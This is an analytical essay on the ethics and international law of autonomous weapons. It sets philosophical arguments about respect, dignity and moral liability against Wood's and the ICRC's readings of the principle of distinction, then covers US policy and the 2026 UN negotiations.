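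Sparrow has another argument for those who see the robot as a tool. He says that what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on convention. For example, mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though the dead person doesn't suffer. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that are allowed to kill, and infers that sending one to kill people also expresses disrespect for their humanity.

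He accepts that this makes the case weaker than critics might like. If people became used to autonomous weapons, the convention could disappear. The survey is also uncertain evidence of how people would view a perfect machine, because respondents who dislike killer robots may be imagining robots that make mistakes.

In a 2016 response to *Robots and Respect*, Jenkins and Purves call the contrast between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory". They add that using machines is consistent with respect if the machines would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. Skerker and colleagues point out that a perfect machine would also give enemy soldiers better assurance that it would spare them if they surrendered. They read Nagel as more concerned with why someone is attacked than with who attacks. On this reading, an attack treats people with respect if it responds to something they chose,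 such as becoming a combatant, and a machine could meet that condition.

Skerker and colleagues also argue that weapons widely regarded as evil in themselves, such as poison gas, cause gratuitous suffering, which autonomous weapons need not do. Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), disputes this explanation, because weapons that armies accept also cause terrible suffering. He concludes that using a weapon that is evil in itself is "a moral tragedy even if it saves lives", but that only the most hardline deontologists would refuse to use one no matter how many lives were at stake.

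### Where the case for autonomy is strongest

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow concedes that the case for autonomy is stronger in restricted domains, including attacks on warships, tanks, self-propelled artillery and aircraft within a defined area. Machines might identify these targets more reliably than people do, so he rejects the claim that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate. The main remaining difficulty would be recognising crews who are out of the fight. A ship holed below the waterline, with everyone on board trying to keep it afloat, may look the same on radar as an operational warship.

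If the respect argument succeeds, it also applies to weapons that target warships and tanks, because these have people inside, and a weapon that selects a warship also selects its crew for death. The argument therefore applies even where machines are most accurate. The only weapons it does not cover are those that attack unmanned targets, such as incoming missiles.

This also answers an objection by Madock, who imagines countries agreeing to settle their disputes with battles between robots in an empty zone. Madock argues that these battles must be permissible because nobody would be hurt, but that the right-reasons and respect arguments would forbid them, since the robots would still lack reasons and could not respect each other. Madock concludes that both arguments must be wrong. But neither argument clearly forbids a battle in which nobody can die. The right-reasons argument concerns decisions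 about life and death, and Sparrow demands respect for people, whereas a robot has no humanity to disrespect.

### A permission that soldiers give only to each other

Skerker and colleagues try to repair the respect argument with a theory of why soldiers may kill each other. They argue that people normally have a right not to be attacked, but that those who join an army in effect give up this right towards enemy soldiers who follow the rules, and in return gain permission to attack those soldiers. On this theory, soldiers can give up the right only towards someone who can bear duties, which requires understanding what a life is worth to the person living it. A machine has no life of its own to value, so soldiers cannot have given it permission to attack them.

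Enemy soldiers give an officer permission to target them, but the officer cannot pass that permission on to a machine. Clients let their tax accountant read their financial records, but this does not allow the accountant to send the records to another firm. Similarly, an officer who delegates the choice of targets to a machine exceeds what the enemy soldiers agreed to. All of the machine's human targets are then illegitimate, even if it distinguishes combatants from civilians perfectly.

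This theory avoids the problem of bad motives because it requires only the capacity for moral reasoning, not its exercise. A hateful soldier who has that capacity can hold the permission. Skerker and colleagues conclude that a person and a machine could reach the same decision and carry out the same attack without performing the same action.

Skerker and colleagues grant that unsophisticated autonomous weapons are only tools, so their objection covers only sophisticated ones. Under their theory, an officer could use a crude weapon that fires at anyone in an area, provided every such attack was lawful, but not a machine that recognises each person who has surrendered. Soldiers negotiating such an agreement in advance would probably prefer to allow the machine and prohibit the crude weapon.

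However, people can prefer one kind of attack to another without permitting either. Sparrow discusses a claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army. He replies that such consent is in effect coerced, because both options threaten people who did nothing to cause the conflict. His reply is weaker for volunteer soldiers, who chose to accept some risk of attack.

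Skerker and colleagues call their theory controversial, and aim mainly to explain why so many people find killing by robots grotesque. One of the three does not share that feeling, and does not find death by robot worse than death at the hands of a terrorist.

### Dignity and the target profile

The dignity argument is the most familiar of the three in public debate. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) has its conclusion as a title. The philosopher Peter Asaro and the legal scholar Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, developed versions of it. The ICRC has also raised ethical objections to replacing human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. The reasoning is roughly this:

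1. Every person has a worth that others must take into account before deciding to kill.
2. An autonomous weapon kills someone because sensor data match a target profile, and nobody considers that person.
3. So the weapon reduces the person to data, which is a wrong even to a lawful target.

Asaro connects this with due process, the right to fair treatment before the state takes away someone's life or liberty. Skerker and colleagues quote him as saying that due process includes a right to challenge how a rule applies and to appeal to "informed human rationality and understanding". Heyns objected that an algorithm treats people as targets rather than as complete human beings who might meet a different fate.

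Ordinary warfare is a difficult test for the argument that killing someone without considering them individually violates their dignity. An artillery crew may fire at map coordinates without seeing anyone, and a bomber crew may know only that a building is a headquarters. Soldiers under shellfire cannot appeal to anyone's understanding. If such killing violates dignity, so has much of modern war, and the wrong is not specific to autonomous weapons.

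Mines are the closest comparison, since a mine reduces a person to pressure on a plate. Many people find mines especially repugnant, which gives the argument some support. But they may object mainly because mines kill children and farmers for years after a war. A mine that killed only lawful targets would still reduce a person to pressure on a plate, but it is much less obvious that people would find it repugnant.

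A defender of the argument could accept that shelling violates dignity too. Sparrow observes that comparing robots with familiar long-range weapons may make people more uneasy about those weapons instead of more comfortable with robots. Another response is that a gunner judges that a place is a lawful target, whereas an autonomous weapon sorts individual people by their features, with no person judging any of them. Such sorting is closer to treating people as data than shelling is, but it also allows the weapon to spare a medic standing beside a rifleman, which a shell cannot do.

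Asaro's version is more persuasive when an army has time to consider individuals. If software scores a man from his telephone records and a weapon then hunts him for a week, somebody could have examined his case, and he might have had an innocent explanation. Asaro's version is much weaker when a column of tanks is attacking and the alternative to an autonomous weapon is an artillery barrage.

A machine that applied the law perfectly would also lack mercy. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell held his fire when a half-dressed enemy soldier ran past holding up his trousers with both hands, because the man was so visibly a fellow creature. The soldier had not surrendered and was not wounded, so the machine would have classed him, correctly, as a lawful target. Designers could add a rule to spare soldiers who look defenceless, but they would be choosing a policy in advance rather than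 responding to a particular man. Mercy is rare in war, and a soldier who shows it may put comrades at risk. Still, using such machines in place of soldiers would remove the chance that someone spares an enemy the law allows them to kill.

*Crimes of Dispassion* discusses how killing through a system affects the conscience of the people who run it. It quotes the philosopher Günther Anders, who feared that people could become "like screws in a machine", contributing to acts whose effects they cannot see or imagine and would not approve of if they could. This concern also applies to decision-support software. An officer who approves a list of software-generated targets in seconds may give the people on it no more consideration than they would get if an autonomous weapon selected them.

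### Applying the distinction or matching its results

According to all three arguments, right answers would not be enough even if a machine could give them. Sparrow doubts that a machine could give the right answers every time without understanding them. He argues that ethics is "a realm of meanings", and that telling murder from other killing requires understanding concepts such as intention, rights and legitimacy.

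Skerker and colleagues think that a machine without that grasp could follow the rules at least as well as soldiers do. They separate three kinds of mistake. Someone who takes a camera for a gun makes an empirical mistake, someone who reacts too slowly makes a practical one, and someone who weighs the known facts wrongly makes a moral one. A machine could make more moral mistakes than soldiers and still have a better record overall by making fewer of the other two kinds. This explains how a machine could match soldiers, but not how it could match an ideal lawyer, who would make no moral mistakes either. Someone who knows every fact can still make a moral mistake when deciding whether 15 civilian deaths are excessive.

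Perfect results might therefore require real moral understanding. That would answer the philosophical objections, but Madock argues that a machine capable of human-level moral reasoning would deserve the same moral consideration as a soldier, so armies would lose a main reason for sending it in a soldier's place. Madock calls deploying such a machine "utterly pointless". This goes too far, since the machine might still protect civilians better than a soldier would.

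The law requires less than the philosophers do. Its duties bind commanders and states, not the weapon. A commander who understands the principle of distinction could comply with it by using a machine that doesn't understand it, provided there is good reason to trust the machine's results, just as an accountant can keep honest books with a calculator. For a civilian whom the weapon correctly spares, all that matters is that it decided correctly. The case for requiring more than correct decisions rests almost entirely on what attackers owe to the people they may lawfully kill.

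### Legal status and moral liability

A machine could encode the law perfectly and still kill people who have done nothing to deserve attack. The law gives soldiers on both sides the same right to fight, whichever side started the war. Many philosophers, including some members of Skerker's team, think that morality does too, a view called the *moral equality of combatants*. Jeff McMahan, the best-known critic of this view, argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that people become morally liable to attack by being responsible for an unjust threat. Soldiers who defend their country against an unjust invasion are not responsible for such a threat, so in his view the invaders wrong them by killing them, even lawfully.

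Suppose an invading army and the army defending against it both use an autonomous weapon that attacks only lawful targets. The invaders' weapon kills only defending soldiers, and every killing is legal. On McMahan's view, nearly every one of those killings is still a serious moral wrong. The defenders' weapon would spare a civilian minister who planned the invasion but attack conscripts who had little choice about joining it.

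Designers could not sensibly fix this by encoding moral liability instead. The weapon would need information on which side's cause was just and how responsible each person was for the fighting. Skerker and colleagues note that no international body can rule authoritatively on whose cause is just. Each army would presumably program its own cause as just, and might then treat enemy civilians who supported the war as liable too. McMahan himself does not think the law should simply copy the moral standard, partly because both sides usually believe they are in the right. Legal status is therefore safer to encode, even if he is correct about morality.

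His criticism is not specific to autonomous weapons, since it applies equally to human armies. But Matthias's point about dissent is also relevant here. Soldiers can refuse to fight in an unjust war, while a weapon that sorts people only by legal status would work as well for the aggressor as for the defender.

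## Limiting targets, places and times instead

IHL places its duties on commanders and states, so an army might not need a weapon that can tell combatants from civilians. Its people could make the distinction themselves, by using the weapon only where nearly everything that matches its target profile is a lawful target. Crews already do this with torpedoes and anti-missile guns. Lawyers disagree about how widely this method can be used, and especially about whether any choice of place and time would make it lawful to let a weapon select people as targets.

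### Nathan Wood's argument

Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at the Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that critics of autonomous weapons misread the principle. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. IHL imposes obligations on the people who fight, not on their equipment. A rifle cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian, and nobody thinks it has to.
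2. The principle of distinction governs attacks. A weapon is unlawful in itself only if nobody could direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires.
3. People who know an autonomous weapon's weaknesses can choose a place and a task in which those weaknesses do little harm.
4. So a weapon's inability to recognise civilians restricts where an army may use it, but does not make it unlawful everywhere.

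Michael Schmitt made a similar argument in 2012 in reply to the Human Rights Watch report *Losing Humanity*, which he said blurred the difference between a weapon that is unlawful in itself and an unlawful use of a lawful weapon. Wood thinks critics respected this difference for a few years and then overlooked it, and gives Sparrow's article on surrender as an example. That is a little unfair to Sparrow, whose contrast between a tight and a long leash is about how people use a weapon.

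Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians usually work there, including cleaners and secretaries, and the centre is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises combat dress would kill the soldiers, but would also shoot three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The attacker knows this in advance. Wood concludes that if the bomb is lawful, the drone is too, and that an attacker who has both must normally use the drone because it kills fewer civilians.

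The comparison is persuasive about civilian deaths, but a drone that goes from room to room, unlike a bomb, will meet soldiers who have had time to drop their weapons and raise their hands. In the example, the drone kills every soldier in the building. Wood writes in a footnote that a weapon guaranteed to kill all enemy combatants would break the ban on fighting so that there are no survivors. Autonomous weapons therefore arguably need some minimal way to recognise people who are hors de combat, unless their users limit them to single strikes. The drone in the command centre would need this too, so even under Wood's argument the weapon would have to make part of the distinction itself.

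### An anti-missile gun and a drone over a town

A gun that defends a warship against missiles fits the argument closely. Its radar picks out objects that approach at a certain speed and on a certain course. A missile is a military objective by nature, and it has no crew who could surrender. The gun has a short range, and a sailor can switch it off. The crew's main remaining judgment is whether an aircraft might approach in the same way, which they can check before they turn on the automatic mode.

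A drone that searches a town for enemy fighters for six hours is very different, although both weapons are autonomous.

| | Anti-missile gun at sea | Drone hunting people in a town |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a strike | A fast object heading for the ship | A person who seems to be carrying a weapon |
| What else could trigger one | Occasionally an aircraft | Farmers, guards, police officers, people with tools |
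| Whether the target can become protected before the strike | Practically never | Yes, by surrendering, being wounded or ceasing to take part |
| What the users have to foresee | Air traffic near the ship | What everyone in the town might do for six hours |

The gun's users have made nearly every legal judgement before they activate it, but the drone's users cannot do so because the facts that decide a person's status do not exist at that point.

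Wood accepts that it is practically impossible for soldiers or machines to tell fighters from civilians when the fighters wear no uniform and nobody is fighting. A cautious program would treat each person as a civilian until it detected that person using a weapon against friendly forces or protected people. It would miss lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by telephone. Wood expects such a program to hit few protected people, but that depends on how often civilians in the town use weapons in self-defence. A shopkeeper who shoots at soldiers looting the shop, for example, remains a protected civilian, though a camera may record the same movements as in an ambush.

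### Where Wood and the ICRC part

The ICRC also maintains, in its 2025 paper, that humans must decide whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision to a machine. It even agrees with Wood that the human's decisive act is activating the weapon. Wood describes everything after that as the execution of a process, like the flight of a shell.

Wood and the ICRC disagree about what counts as one attack. For Wood, the drone in the command centre carries out a single attack, which its user has directed at a military objective, and the cleaner with the mop is an incidental casualty. For the ICRC, a weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and engages a person or object, and each attack has to be lawful. On that view, the cleaner is the target of an attack. Military advantage can justify incidental civilian deaths if they are not excessive, but never an attack directed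 at a civilian.

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" but does not say how to count them, and the ICRC acknowledges that views differ. Wood's way of counting is plausible for one building full of soldiers but would be dangerous for a whole town. An army could call the town a single objective and treat every misidentified resident as collateral damage, so the presumption of civilian status would have almost no effect. The Protocol already forbids bombarding separate military objectives in a town as if they were one, and the same reasoning should apply to a drone that searches the streets between them.

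They also set different standards of certainty. The ICRC wants every possible strike to be lawful, although it softens this by asking users to consider changes that are "reasonably foreseeable". Wood asks whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission, and would allow a cruder one when failure could be disastrous, for example when the Allies needed to capture a bridge over the Rhine intact in 1945.

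Wood argues that the duty to take precautions requires an army to choose the drone over the bomb. The ICRC argues that the same duty may require an army to choose a weapon that a person can stop over an autonomous one that acts too fast for anyone to intervene. Both can be right, because what the duty requires depends on which weapons the army has available. Wood's example includes only a bomb and an autonomous drone. If the army also had a drone with a human operator who could tell a mop from a rifle, the duty would probably require that one.

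Under its stricter standard, the ICRC concludes that users may use autonomous weapons only against targets whose legal classification will probably stay the same. Warships and radars meet this condition, but people do not. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using an autonomous weapon against people would not carry a significant risk of violations, and it wants a treaty to prohibit such uses. Wood would instead judge them case by case.

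### A front line without civilians

The ICRC's position is hardest to defend on an evacuated front line. Suppose both armies wear uniforms, and the 1,000 people left in a strip of land are 990 enemy soldiers and ten residents who refused to leave. One army sends in weapons with a classifier that correctly labels 95% of soldiers and 95% of civilians.

In a district where only 1% of people are fighters, about five of every six people this classifier flags would be civilians. In the evacuated strip, it would flag about 940 soldiers and, on average, half a civilian, so about one flagged person in 1,900 would be a civilian. The software is the same in both places, so almost all of the distinction between soldiers and civilians in the strip comes from the people who chose that location, and on this point Wood has the stronger argument.

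The result for people who are hors de combat is much worse. Suppose 50 of the 990 soldiers are incapacitated by wounds or trying to surrender, and the classifier recognises only uniforms. It would flag about 47 of the 50, nearly a hundred times the number of civilians it would flag. Roughly one in 20 of the people it flags would therefore be protected. Evacuating residents does not reduce this number, and heavier fighting increases it.

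Wood replies that the law protects people whom an attacker should recognise as hors de combat, and that what an attacker should recognise depends on the information available. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and see who is holding a rifle, but the crew of a jet firing at the same trench cannot, and the law does not expect them to. A badly wounded soldier is also still a lawful target if they keep fighting. Wood adds that machines can already recognise common gestures of surrender, citing claims about South Korean sentry guns.

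This works for weapons that act from far away, but a small drone that flies up to one soldier is more like the infantry than the jet, since its camera may record raised hands from a few metres away. Wood says that a weapon's sensors and its distance from the fighting affect how much care its users must take, so by his standard these drones should have to recognise much more than artillery does. An army should not be able to escape that duty by fitting a worse camera. But the rule about choosing the less harmful weapon is written to protect civilians, so it may not prevent this.

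The number of weapons also matters, because a drone that makes only one strike cannot attack the people it has just wounded, but a second drone can. The ICRC warns that swarms of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury may strike people already out of the fight until nobody is left alive, which could amount to denying quarter. This is close to the concern in Wood's footnote. The ICRC and Wood therefore disagree less about swarms than about a single drone launched at soldiers advancing across an empty field. In that case, a ban on all autonomous weapons against people is hardest to justify by the principle of distinction alone. The ICRC also relies on ethical objections, including those about dignity.

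Wood has moved further from the ICRC on one point. In 2021 he and Steven Umbrello argued that soldiers who have no way to harm their attackers may already be hors de combat. Wood now calls that wider view arguably incorrect, because people who are neither captured nor incapacitated can still choose to fight.

### How limits stand in for judgement

For autonomous weapons that attack objects, the ICRC proposes several limits that users would have to combine. Each limit removes the need for some judgements but not others.

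| Limit | What users no longer need the weapon to judge | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Only objects that are military by nature | Whether the enemy is using a civilian object | Civilian objects with similar signatures; crews who have surrendered |
| Only places without civilians | Who is a civilian and whether incidental deaths are excessive | People who enter unexpectedly |
| A short period and a small area | How the situation will develop over days | Changes that happen within minutes |
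| A maximum number of strikes | Nothing, but it caps the harm from a repeated mistake | The mistakes made before the cap |
| Supervision and a way to stop the weapon | Cases that a person notices in time | Jammed links; events too fast for people |

No single limit is enough. Wood acknowledges that missiles designed to home in on military radars can strike civilian radar stations, and that some anti-tank weapons that detect engine noise or ground vibrations can mistake farm or construction machinery for tanks. A rule about target types would permit both weapons, so users would also need to know what else is in the area.

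A shorter mission leaves less time for civilians to enter the area. Suppose, as a simple case, that they enter at random, on average once every 100 hours. The probability that at least one arrives within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/100), which is about 0.2% for a ten-minute mission, 21% for a day and 81% for a week. If the area is twice as large and civilians enter twice as often, the probability for a day rises to 38%.

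A bombardment can drive an entire village into an area in one night, so civilians do not arrive at random. Recent observation of the area is better evidence of civilian presence than a long-term average, which is one reason the law requires attackers to keep gathering information until the strike where feasible.

States have tried such limits before. A 1996 treaty on mines required measures such as fences, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. According to the ICRC, an overwhelming majority of states found this insufficient for mines that people set off, and in 1997 they banned those mines but not mines designed for vehicles. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions similarly exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself. Many states have therefore accepted limits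 rather than a ban for weapons aimed at objects, but the experience with mines suggests that limits fail when a weapon reacts to people and stays in place for years. A drone that flies for ten minutes does not stay in place that long, but it can still react to people.

### What a legal review can verify

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine, before they adopt any new weapon, whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider how the army normally expects to use the weapon, but they cannot approve each attack in advance.

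A review can verify a weapon's limits much more easily than a claim that it recognises civilians. Testers can check whether the weapon stays inside a boundary, shuts down after ten minutes and obeys an order to abort. They can also read the target profile and try the sensors in fog or at night. Testing whether the weapon recognises civilians may take thousands of tests for each kind of person it could meet.

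The reviewers cannot know whether a field will be empty on the day of an attack, whether a commander under pressure will extend the mission, or how the enemy will adapt. They also have to apply their own government's answer to disputed questions, such as whether the cleaner with the mop counts as an incidental casualty.

Software updates are a further problem because, according to the ICRC, a change affecting how a weapon selects or engages targets requires a new review. An army that retrains its classifier every few weeks would have to review it each time, or approve the retraining procedure and hope that each new version is as safe as the last.

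The ICRC would prohibit weapons whose users cannot understand, predict and explain their effects, and lists systems with machine learning among the likely examples. This is convincing for a weapon that continues to learn after launch, because the system that attacks is no longer the one that reviewers tested. It is less convincing for a classifier that stops learning before launch, because testers can estimate how often it is wrong in given conditions, even if nobody can explain each of its labels. Wood similarly says that probabilistic software in general makes prediction harder but not impossible.

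### Directive 3000.09

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgement can consist of deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon, so a person need not approve every strike.

The directive requires realistic testing and a legal review. A weapon must also complete its attacks within a period and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Weapons exempt from this approval include supervised weapons, such as the anti-missile gun, that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects. A weapon that selects people as targets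 does not qualify for that exemption, but the directive does not ban it.

This policy is closer to Wood's position than to the ICRC's. It sets limits on time and area, and officials decide case by case on systems that attack people.

The policy may soon change. In June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering an update within 90 days, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Chinese news report that relays Washington Post reporting. The government had published no new version by late September.

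### The 2026 negotiations

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to agree on elements for an international instrument, and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

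The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the result to diplomats the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements affirm that IHL applies, require control and human judgement, and include measures to reduce risks. Users must be able to understand a weapon's expected effects in different circumstances.

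An August draft had gone further, requiring weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to a working paper by the ICRC (2026) that supported those requirements. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats removed the words "predictable and reliable" in the last 15 hours of the talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) adds that they also secured the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Without naming anyone, Austria told the other delegations that a few states had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

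Of the two deletions, removing reliability is harder to defend. States that want autonomous weapons had an obvious reason to object to having people review every target before a strike, since the weapon would then no longer be autonomous in the usual sense. But Wood's case for autonomous weapons assumes that they function reliably and that their users can predict what will probably happen. Without those conditions, a commander cannot choose a safe place or time.

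The wording on human control can also be read in different ways. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgement" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. Greece preferred the earlier phrase, "human judgement and control", but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript.

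The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The parties instead asked the experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, and criticised the delay in prohibiting weapons that target people.

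Russia mainly argues that existing law already covers these weapons. In September it told the United Nations meeting that it saw no convincing reason for further restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. It gave no evidence that the weapons could reduce harm. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Most governments at the conference replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind, and Austria had warned earlier that differing national interpretations could undermine the law.

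Russia is right that the principle of distinction already applies, but this does not settle how to apply it. Wood and the ICRC start from the same treaty articles and reach opposite conclusions about the cleaner with the mop. A new instrument would help most if it settled whether an army may launch a weapon that it expects to mistake some civilians for soldiers, or made the question unnecessary by prohibiting autonomous attacks on people. A text that only repeats that users must comply with IHL would leave each army to decide this for itself.
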